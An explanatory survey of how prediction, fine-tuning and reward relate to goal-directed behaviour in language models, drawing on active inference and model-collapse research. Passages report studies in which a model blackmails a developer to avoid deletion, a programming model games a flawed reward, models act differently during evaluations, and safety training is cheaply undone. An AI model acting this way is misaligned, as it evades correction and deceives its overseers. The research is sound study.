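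Such selection requires models to differ in their effects, and those effects must return to the lineage that caused them. Text on the open web is poorly suited to this because every developer can train on it, so a model that made the web more predictable would help its competitors as much as its own successors. For the same reason, rotating learners through parallel environments reduced steering in the simplest of the 2020 tests.

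When a company trains a model on its own users' replies, however, the training data reflects the effects its earlier model had on those users. If the company kept whichever version predicted the replies best, it would favour versions that made users more predictable, much as the simulated news recommenders did.

Companies have little reason to choose a chatbot for how well it predicts its customers, since customers don't pay for that. Cursor, for example, tests each new version of Composer and measures how often users keep its edits. Selecting on such measures could change users too, but towards whatever the company measures. If a developer compares models by their error on a fixed collection of human text, no model can lower its error by changing the world.

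### What happens when models learn from model-written text

Researchers have studied an extreme version of the first route, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Performance declines over the generations, an effect called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable if the training data contain no human-made examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites Shumailov and others, who found that rare events vanish from the models' output and that the models' behaviour narrows. *SynthSentry* cites similar declines in image generators and programming models.

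Rare things disappear first because a finite sample may miss them. If an expression occurs in one text in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns frequencies by counting then never produces the expression, and neither do its successors. The expression can return if the training data also includes human text. If 10 of every 1,000 training texts are human, it has a 1% chance of coming back in any generation, and if 500 are, the chance is 39%.

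*The Deterministic Horizon* analyses the case in which the data follow a bell curve. Each generation estimates the curve's spread from data that already contain the previous generation's errors, so the errors compound. For example, if each generation fits a curve to 100 samples from the one before, using the standard maximum-likelihood method, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, reaching 37% of the original after 100 generations. Even a little real data limits this loss. If each sample has a 1% chance of coming from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 66% of its starting value, or about 95% if the chance is 10%.

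Researchers disagree about how much mixing in human data helps with real models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews proofs that repeated training is stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. It also reviews a proof by Dohmatob and others that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse* reports that in this second line of work, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

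The two results use different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. By one standard, training is stable if errors stop growing from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and others ask whether a model keeps improving as it gets more data, which it can fail to do even if its errors stay within bounds.

The experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulate the practical case, in which human text keeps arriving but model-written text arrives faster. The training set grows at each of six stages, while the share of real data falls from 100% to 15%. People's choices about what to publish and developers' filtering will also affect which text survives into later training sets.

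Model collapse is poor evidence that models influence the world on purpose. The bell curve narrows even though nothing selects outputs for their effects. Researchers decide to feed the outputs back, and the models do nothing to bring this about. Collapse also makes models worse at predicting human writing, the task they originally learned.

Training each model on its predecessor's output can still look like a retreat to a dark room, because text with less variety is easier to predict. Suppose a model learns the frequencies of the two-symbol texts by counting, and each successor does the same with a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Chance variation will eventually make every text the same, and surprisal will be zero. The final text will be 00 with a probability of ½, and 10 or 11 with a probability of ¼ each. These were the three texts' shares at the start, so texts that were easier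 to predict had no advantage. If the models were steering towards predictable text, 00 should be the final text more than half the time.

### The dispute over grounding and passivity

Kulveit and colleagues were partly answering *Generating meaning*, an article by Giovanni Pezzulo and others. As Kulveit's group summarizes it, the article accepts that language models and organisms both have generative models, but holds that the two acquire these models in fundamentally different ways. On this view, an organism learns by acting on its surroundings for a purpose and predicting what will happen. Its knowledge therefore rests on sensation and movement, which give it a core understanding of the world and a sense that things matter.

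In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) develop this contrast, calling the training of current AI systems largely passive because somebody else selects the data. Robots that build on language models learn words first and connect them to sights and movements later, whereas a child handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile". The brain's map of space seems to start from built-in activity, which the animal adjusts to its surroundings by moving around.

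Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* that a language model can write that an avocado is soft but has never pressed one and felt it give. They accept that one can treat each token as an action, as reinforcement learning does, but call these pseudo-actions because the model has no separate part that chooses actions and signals to the predicting part what to expect.

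Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. They distinguish having a tangible body from being physically situated, which means interacting with some part of the universe. Language models are situated, since their outputs affect people and some of those effects return as text. A faster loop with more data would make them more like organisms. In the interview, Kulveit applied the same idea to muscles. A muscle that couldn't contract would be only a sense organ for its own position. If it gradually gained the power to contract towards the predicted position, perception would gradually become action without much change deeper in the brain.

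Pezzulo and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. If so, a lack of grounding may not matter much for what a model can understand. It matters even less for whether a system steers its environment. A thermostat can control a room's temperature even if neither it nor its designers know what warmth feels like, and text alone can carry feedback.

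Their contrast also identifies a difference that a faster loop would not remove. An organism's body signals whether things are going well or badly, so the organism has needs from the start. In the terms used here, the body supplies firm and specific predictions. Kulveit accepts that a model with only pretraining has no real equivalent, and that without one, an active inference system would by default just make its surroundings more predictable. Even that default requires a process that selects actions by the prediction error that follows them, and retraining on web text doesn't do this.

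Kulveit suggested that fine-tuning may give a model the fixed beliefs it otherwise lacks, for example about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted this because people could undo the safety training of very large models for less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism differs from the human one. A person's fixed predictions are present from birth and shape everything learned afterwards, whereas fine-tuning comes after the model has learned most of what it knows.

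## What fine-tuning adds to a predictor

Fine-tuning can give a language model the firm, specific preferences that pretraining doesn't. Fine-tuning by imitation does this only through the choice of examples, while reinforcement learning can directly reward an output's effects.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that fine-tuning by imitation keeps the next-token loss of pretraining. The example responses exist before training starts, so, as in pretraining, the model is not rewarded for the effects of its outputs.

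Imitation can still pass on a preference if somebody chose the examples for their results. Suppose a model writes a 0 or a 1 equally often, and a user replies with a 0 or a 1. Users always answer a 0 with a 0, and they answer a 1 with either symbol at random. The developers want users to reply with 0, so they keep only the conversations in which users did. Two-thirds of those conversations begin with 0, and a model that learns to predict them will write 0 two-thirds of the time. It now favours the symbol more likely to get the reply the developers want, because of how they selected the conversations, even though its loss measured only prediction.

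In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm selects symbols according to the user's replies. The model writes a symbol, the user replies, and the algorithm makes that symbol more probable if the reply was 0. If users changed their habits and began replying 0 to a 1, further training would make the model more likely to write 1. A model trained only to imitate the old conversations would keep writing 0 until someone collected new ones and trained it on them.

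Reinforcement learning can therefore meet the conditions for pursuing a goal, but it selects outputs by reward instead of prediction error. The reward also provides firmness, because it stays the same whatever the model predicts, and specificity, because it favors particular results.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

An algorithm that maximized reward alone would produce a model that always gives the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward measured people's preferences perfectly. If people liked one poem slightly better than all others, the model would answer every request for a poem with that one.

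Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π₀(x) be the probability the base model gives to an output x, π(x) the probability the tuned model gives to it, and r(x) its reward. The algorithm then maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the base model, and β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. Because r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

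J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The products π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. At the optimum, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. A single reward at the end of a long task can therefore raise the probability of the steps that led to it.

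Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second answer's probability rises to 0.74/1.64 ≈ 0.45. With β = 0.5, the second product is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and the probability rises to 0.86. An answer with zero probability under the base model would stay at zero for any finite reward.

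The formula also applies to the model whose users reply with 0 or 1. If a reply of 0 earns a reward of 2, writing 0 earns 2 on average and writing 1 earns 1. If the model starts out equally likely to write either and β = 1, its probability of writing 0 rises to e²/(e² + e) = 0.73. Pretraining would have left that probability at 0.5, because no prediction could have changed the replies.

### Inference towards a preferred distribution

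Korbak and colleagues show that this optimum is also the answer to a problem in Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, and the evidence is that the output is good, where exp(r/β) gives the probability of that evidence for each output. Such a probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or less. Only differences between rewards affect the optimum, so one can subtract 2 from both rewards in the example. With β = 1, the answers then have probabilities of 0.135 and 1 of being good. Bayes' rule gives the second answer a probability of

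(0.1 × 1)/(0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.45

A program could get the same result without fine-tuning by sampling answers from the base model and keeping every copy of the second answer but only a random 13.5% of the copies of the first. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the same distribution.

The connection to active inference is close. Dividing J by −β gives the average, under π, of the logarithm of π(x) divided by π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). Free energy has the same form, with the tuned model as the current belief and the product below the line as the generative model. Korbak and colleagues note that active inference likewise describes an agent as a generative model that moves towards a distribution representing desired behaviour. (Buckley also worked on the simulated agent that looks for its expected temperature.)

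But the evidence in this inference, that the model's next answer is good, is assumed rather than observed. The reward defines what "good" means, so if the rewards were swapped, the same inference would lower the second answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.015. The starting probabilities come from the base model, but the preference comes from the reward, just as the heat-seeking agent's preferred temperature came from its designers.

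Korbak and colleagues argue that this kind of fine-tuning works because of the divergence, not the reward maximization. Rewarding a model without the divergence penalty makes its text less fluent and varied, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This explains well why tuned models still write fluently. But these methods still need a source of preferences, because somebody has to specify the desired distribution.

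The formula describes where training would end, but real training may stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why, in some experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training.

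### Predicting versus acting

If a base model predicts people accurately, any reward that changes its probabilities will make it predict them less accurately. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this decline by comparing the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's judgements. The models were tested on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent BBC news and conversations with chat assistants.

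The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models throughout, even on the chat data, which resemble what the tuned models learned to produce. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal in nats, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, and the tuned models still did worse.

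Overconfidence alone would not explain the result. In another test, Llama 2 models guessed the last word of a story passage, and only the order of their guesses counted. After fine-tuning, the average number of guesses needed rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The tuned models were much more confident on their own text, however. They gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models reading their own text. On text written by people, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models.

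Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 of a tuned model's 100 answers. Long phrases recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to a blueprint. Base models didn't show this pattern, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that the wording of both kinds of model was about equally varied.

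Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is fundamental. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to limit its uncertainty about what it will write later, whereas a good predictor of human text has to preserve that uncertainty. The two-answer example shows how much of this follows from the reward alone. Suppose people really do give the first answer 90% of the time:

| Model | Probability of second answer | Surprisal of people's answers (nats) | Surprisal of its own answers (nats) |
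| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.78 | 0.41 |
| Tuned, β = 0.2 | 0.9996 | 7.02 | 0.004 |

Predictions of people get worse in every tuned model. The model's own answers first become harder to predict, because a moderate reward evens out the odds, and become easier to predict only when the reward outweighs the penalty by enough. Had the reward favoured the answer that was already common, the model's own surprisal would have fallen to 0.08 nats even with β = 1. So a model can come to write very predictable text without planning ahead, and without any reward for predictability. (Researchers can also build a reward from the model's own confidence, which makes predictability the target.)

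### Later tests of the trade-off

Much larger studies have since confirmed that fine-tuning usually makes models worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to what people did in psychological experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants with about 26 million responses. Tuned models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16.

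*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that common fine-tuning methods make models less able to behave unpredictably. More deterministic answers would account for part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. If tuning had only made a model more confident in the answer its base model already favoured, that answer would have matched people's choices just as often, but the matches became less frequent.

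Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in some of the same experiments. On tasks it had not trained on, it predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Fine-tuning therefore improves prediction of people when the target is human behaviour, although it makes prediction of ordinary people worse when the target is a good assistant's behaviour.

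Whether tuning makes a model better or worse at predicting people also depends on how those people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. Base models predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But tuned models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in games people played only once, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries.

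Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of behaviour that tuning favours. After several rounds, people retaliate and hold grudges, while in a single round they play closer to the game-theoretic solution. A model tuned towards approved behaviour predicts people better where they behave that way. This agrees with the formula, since multiplying probabilities by exp(r/β) improves a prediction if the base model had underestimated the rewarded behaviour.

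Newer tuned models are also more confident on their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five tuned models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect isn't due to one model writing simpler text than the others. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show this effect. Among tuned models, it was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

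The researchers also followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 through its training. Imitation training produced the effect only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Training on pairs of answers ranked by preference extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

Imitation and training on ranked pairs both use existing text, so the model didn't need feedback from its own outputs to become more confident on them. G. and Lindsey suggest that this confidence may build on itself. Even base models become more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, so if fine-tuning makes assistant-like text less surprising, each predictable token could make the next one more predictable.

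G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character to enacting one, with the model treating its outputs as actions that affect its later inputs. Another of their experiments supports this. When asked to think of a food and explain its appeal, tuned models kept choosing the same few foods, whereas base models varied. When the researchers started the answer with a different food, the base model's entropy fell because the opening narrowed the possibilities, but the tuned model's entropy rose, as if the opening had disrupted a choice it had already made. The tuned model seems to commit to a topic before it writes, but the experiment doesn't show that it chose the topic in order to make its text predictable.

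### A reward-shaped policy or an assistant character

Researchers disagree about what kind of system fine-tuning produces. On one view, it turns a predictor into a policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs, shaped by training to earn reward. Composer, the programming model that learned to make broken tool calls, fits this view well. Hardly any programmer in its training text would deliberately make a broken tool call when a task looked hard, but the flawed reward favored doing so. Networks have also learned to play chess and Go by reinforcement learning from random starting parameters, without human examples, so their skill at pursuing goals can't have come from imitating people.

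On another reading, the tuned model is still a predictor, and fine-tuning has mainly changed which character it predicts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this view by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant. On this view, training on an answer makes the model more like a character who would give it.

The best evidence for the character reading comes from cases where training a model on one behavior unexpectedly changes others. Models that learned to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people, which nobody had rewarded. The character reading explains this, because somebody who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is likely to be malicious. When researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, training on the same code no longer had this effect,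 which fits the character reading because somebody who writes insecure code on request is following instructions.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a tuned model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the model runs the character like an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent (a "shoggoth") that plays the character for its own purposes. In between, the model has a simple mechanism for switching characters.

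They illustrate this middle possibility with a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers reward the model for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when somebody mentions the Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system still misleads its users, and one has to look at the reward to understand why.

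One of their experiments concerns the link between prediction and preference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. Heads would give the assistant a task it preferred, and tails would give it a request to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 versions, including ones in which tails led to that task. The base model typically gave the two sides about even odds.

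The tuned model's forecast of a coin toss was thus biased towards the outcome the assistant preferred, much like the optimistic predictions that active inference attributes to animals. If such a model writes both sides of a conversation, its prediction comes true in the text. But the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, so accurate prediction didn't create it. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, the assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go well for the assistant. The result still counts against the strictest version of the character reading, in which the model only predicts each speaker as accurately as it can.

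### The self-predictor account

A July 2026 post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, proposes that a fine-tuned model predicts itself, and that its actions are predictions that come true because it makes them. On this account the model has no reward or utility function, and "it's just prediction all the way down". The post accepts that a simulator doesn't act directly and has no stable core, but argues that fine-tuning and tools change both. Tools give the model's outputs consequences, and fine-tuning limits which situations and behaviours it can easily simulate. The post also argues that a model dealing with people benefits from working out what they expect of it, and therefore from having a model of itself.

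It then defines actions and goals as kinds of belief:

- An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action for a person who grabs the glass whenever they believe they will.
- A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for the same person. "The sun will rise" isn't one, because it doesn't depend on their actions, and neither is "I will freeze", because they consider it unlikely.

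Defining an action as any self-fulfilling belief is too broad, since believing "I will be hydrated" also helps to make it true. An appendix therefore restricts actions to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that carries all the information passing from the predictor's beliefs to whatever moves its body or runs its tools. This set includes "I grab the glass" but not "I will be hydrated", which affects the muscles only through the belief about grabbing the glass.

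The post applies the account to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model often recognized a test scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to behave unethically when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. In one case, it faced deletion and had material it could use to blackmail a developer. It identified the scenario as a safety test and still chose the unethical option, writing, "This perfectly fits the scenario."

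According to the post, an agent with stable preferences would either want to blackmail the developer or not, regardless of what it thought of the setting. A predictor would instead produce the continuation that makes the most coherent story, and a story that gives blackmail material to an AI facing deletion probably leads to blackmail. The case fits this account, but it also fits the other readings. An assistant character might play along with what it thinks is a game, and a policy might have learned that solving puzzles earns reward. Even an agent with stable preferences could behave this way if it preferred to give testers what they seem to expect.

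The post also draws on experiments in which an AI assistant was in a similar position. *The Artificial Self* describes these experiments, where the assistant had a goal and had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. According to the post, changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choice about as much as changing its goal. A self-predictor should respond like this, because it would expect itself to act differently if it had a different idea of who it is. But we would expect the same result under the character reading, since a new description introduces a new character.

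### What selects among self-fulfilling beliefs

The main difficulty for the self-predictor account is that opposite predictions can fulfil themselves equally well. A person who believes "I will grab the glass" grabs it, and one who believes "I will leave the glass" leaves it, so neither has any prediction error. Similarly, the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run at 5% and 60% were both accurate once published. Something besides accuracy has to determine which belief the predictor adopts.

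According to the post, the predictor adopts whichever belief best fits the situation and its own biases. For an assistant, many of those biases come from fine-tuning, so even if the running model doesn't pursue reward, reward shaped what it expects. This doesn't refute the self-prediction account, which describes how a tuned model works, not how it came to work that way. But it means the account can't explain the model's goals by prediction alone.

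The post also describes a gap in its account of long-term goals. Few Olympic medallists expected to win a medal when they took up their sport, so for most of them winning wasn't a goal by the post's definition. The post proposes to fix this with a drive, which is a bias towards "I will win an Olympic medal" so strong that beliefs about diet and training change to fit it. This drive is the same thing as a prior preference, and the post leaves its full mathematical treatment to future work.

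The definition of a goal also includes foreseen side effects. Someone who cycles to work expects the tyres to wear down, and they wear down only because of the cycling, so worn tyres count as a goal. Kenton and colleagues' test gives the more natural answer that worn tyres are not a goal, because the cyclist would still ride to work if the tyres never wore out.

The claim that everything a system does is prediction also overlooks the difference between how the system was trained and what it does. A network that produces probabilities for the next token may compute them by comparing the results of different plans. Similarly, a child in an example from Astral Codex Ten learns addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word, but later adds by carrying the one.

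### Observations that would separate the readings

The readings overlap, and a single model could fit more than one of them. Reinforcement learning could shape a character, and a character could act by predicting itself. But in their simple forms they make different predictions:

| Experiment | Reward-shaped policy | Assistant character | Self-predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model in training documents that it behaves in some way, without examples or reward | Little change | It behaves that way | It behaves that way |
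| Reward something that no plausible character would do | It learns this easily | It resists, or its character changes | It learns this once it expects it of itself |
| Have two models play the same character and read each other's text | No particular difference | Little difference | Each treats its own text differently |
| Change only what the model expects itself to do next | Little change | Little change | Its action changes |

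Results for the training documents favour the character and self-predictor readings. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this. In another study, Llama Nemotron was trained on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations, and it began to do so. These statements became true because the model had learned them, which is consistent with the self-predictor reading. To distinguish this from the character reading, researchers could compare the effects of statements about the model itself with those of equally frequent statements about a character it is asked to play. A stronger effect for statements about itself would favour the self-predictor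 reading.

Training rewarded Composer for making broken tool calls, which no plausible character would do, and this favours the policy reading. Such cases may become more common. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning will give models more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't belong to any character, although they didn't find their account less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially.

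To compare characters, G. and Lindsey instructed all five of their models to play a pirate, and then a scientist. Each model was still most confident on its own text, so the shared character doesn't explain the whole effect, as we would expect if the self-predictor account were right. But five models will play slightly different pirates, and each may be more confident on its own text just because the style is familiar. Within a single model, entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant.

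The most direct test would change only a model's expectation of its next action, but this is hard to do cleanly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes an agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. In three cases the paper examines, the agent walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. In these cases, an accurate belief about the world was not enough to produce a sensible action. A defender of self-prediction could reply that the relevant belief is "I will go left", which the agent can hold firmly even if it also believes that there is a wall on the left.

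Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. It usually settled on a direction about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice, the forced choice almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. When they replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning from another decision, the forced action followed the replacement. Direct edits to the network's internal state during reasoning had much less effect.

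These results show that what an agent has written about its situation and plans can determine its action. They don't isolate self-prediction, because the transplanted reasoning also contains arguments for going a particular way. Researchers could insert only a forecast, such as a note that the agent usually goes left at this point, and keep the arguments and the reward the same. If the agent then went left more often, even where that earned less, its expectation about itself would be influencing its action. They would also have to compare this with a similar note about another agent, since a model may copy whichever direction the text mentions.

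## Experiments that reward predictability itself

Researchers have rewarded systems for making things more predictable, which training on existing text does not do. They have tested game-playing agents, which can change their surroundings, and language models, which can change their own text. These experiments are the most direct tests of how a pressure towards low prediction error affects behaviour. They can't show where such a pressure would come from, because in every case the designers supplied both the reward and the algorithm that uses it to select actions.

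### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to seek out states like the ones they had already seen. (The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning.) An agent starts each episode of a game with a fresh memory and then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far in the episode.
2. It takes an action and observes the next state.
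3. It receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the distribution gave to that state, which is minus the surprisal.
4. It adds the state to its memory.

After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward per episode.

In Tetris, the distribution records how often a block has occupied each cell of the board. If a cell has been empty in nine out of ten states, the cell scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, when it is empty again and ln 0.1, or −2.30, when it is full. The reward is the sum of these scores over all cells. Growing piles keep filling cells that used to be empty, so over a long game the agent gets the most reward by clearing rows.

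The policy also receives the distribution's parameters, so it can account for how its actions will change what counts as familiar later. In one game, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. The trained agent accepted more surprise at first to find the doors, and had much less afterwards. But it learned to do this only when the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

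On a small Tetris board, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to play almost perfectly. After 3,000 rounds of training it no longer died, and it did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. Two agents rewarded for novelty got worse as training went on, because they kept building new patterns of blocks. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids trained to avoid surprise learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them, while those rewarded for novelty jumped off both.

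These agents steer their surroundings, since training selects their actions by the surprisal that follows.

### Where avoiding surprise takes skill

Berseth and colleagues stress that their method produces skill only in unstable environments, where new things happen whatever the agent does. In a stable environment, an agent that does nothing in particular sees little that is new, so it can avoid surprise without learning anything useful. To tell the two apart, they estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited:

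| Game | Random play | Avoiding surprise | Seeking novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −5.9 | −13.2 | −4.7 |
| Doom, Defend the Line | 19.9 | −23.4 | 19.6 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 |

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. In Tetris and Doom, entropy is almost as high under random play as under novelty seeking, and only the surprise-avoiding agent reduces it much. In the Atari game Berzerk, avoiding surprise hardly changes the entropy.

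Even in unstable games, the agents found ways to avoid surprise without learning to play. In Doom, they ended episodes as soon as possible because the next one would begin in a familiar state, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower and lost, so the researchers let the episode continue after each loss. These strategies resemble Klein's version of the dark room, in which someone lies still until they starve. The agents became skilful partly because the researchers had ruled out easier ways to avoid surprise.

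The same method can also give an agent a specific goal. Berseth and colleagues filled an agent's initial memory with copies of a block pattern, such as a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. These planted memories act as a prior preference. If a cell is full in 100 planted states and empty in the first ten real ones, the distribution still gives a full cell a probability of 100/110, or 0.91. The designers choose the pattern, which determines how specific the preference is, and the number of copies, which determines how long it lasts as real states accumulate.

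### An agent that chooses between avoiding and seeking surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents rewarded either for avoiding surprise or for seeking it in two simple worlds. In a maze where only the agent moved, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, while the surprise-seeking agent explored and reached the goal. In a world where butterflies moved at random, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer creates new arrangements. The surprise-seeking agent learned to leave them alone.

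The researchers then built an agent that switches between the two rewards. Before training, they measured the entropy of the states a random agent visits. At the start of each episode, a selection algorithm chooses whether to reward or penalize surprise. At the end, it compares the episode's entropy with the random agent's and favours whichever choice makes the larger percentage difference. For example, if entropy is 20 for the random agent, 18 when avoiding surprise and 30 when seeking it, the differences are 10% and 50%, so the agent will mostly seek surprise.

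This agent learned both to explore the maze and to survive in Tetris. Neither fixed reward produced both behaviours. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's own reward. But it did not learn to play Space Invaders or Seaquest well. In those games, skilled and random play produce about the same entropy, so a reward based on entropy can't favour skilled play.

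The adaptive agent's treatment of butterflies also depends on how many there are. If a large map has very many, even a random agent catches plenty, so the adaptive agent avoids them because that makes more difference. It catches nearly all of them when there are very few. The same learning procedure thus leads to opposite behaviour, whereas an agent with a goal in the stronger sense would pursue much the same outcome in both cases.

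### Language models rewarded for confidence

A language model can lower the surprisal of its own output by writing text it can easily predict. In the two-symbol texts, for example, 00 has a probability of ½, and 10 and 11 have ¼ each. If the reward is the logarithm of a text's probability, it is −0.69 for 00 and −1.39 for each of the others. Reinforcement learning would therefore make the model start more of its texts with 0.

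Researchers have used rewards like this to improve reasoning without an answer key. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, gave models 7,500 mathematics problems and had them write seven solutions to each. They scored a solution by how far the model's next-token probabilities were, on average, from giving every token the same probability. Training then made the solutions with above-average scores more likely. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with three billion parameters, as percentages:

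| Test | Before training | Confidence reward | Correct-answer reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what programs output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better on programming tasks that neither model had trained on.

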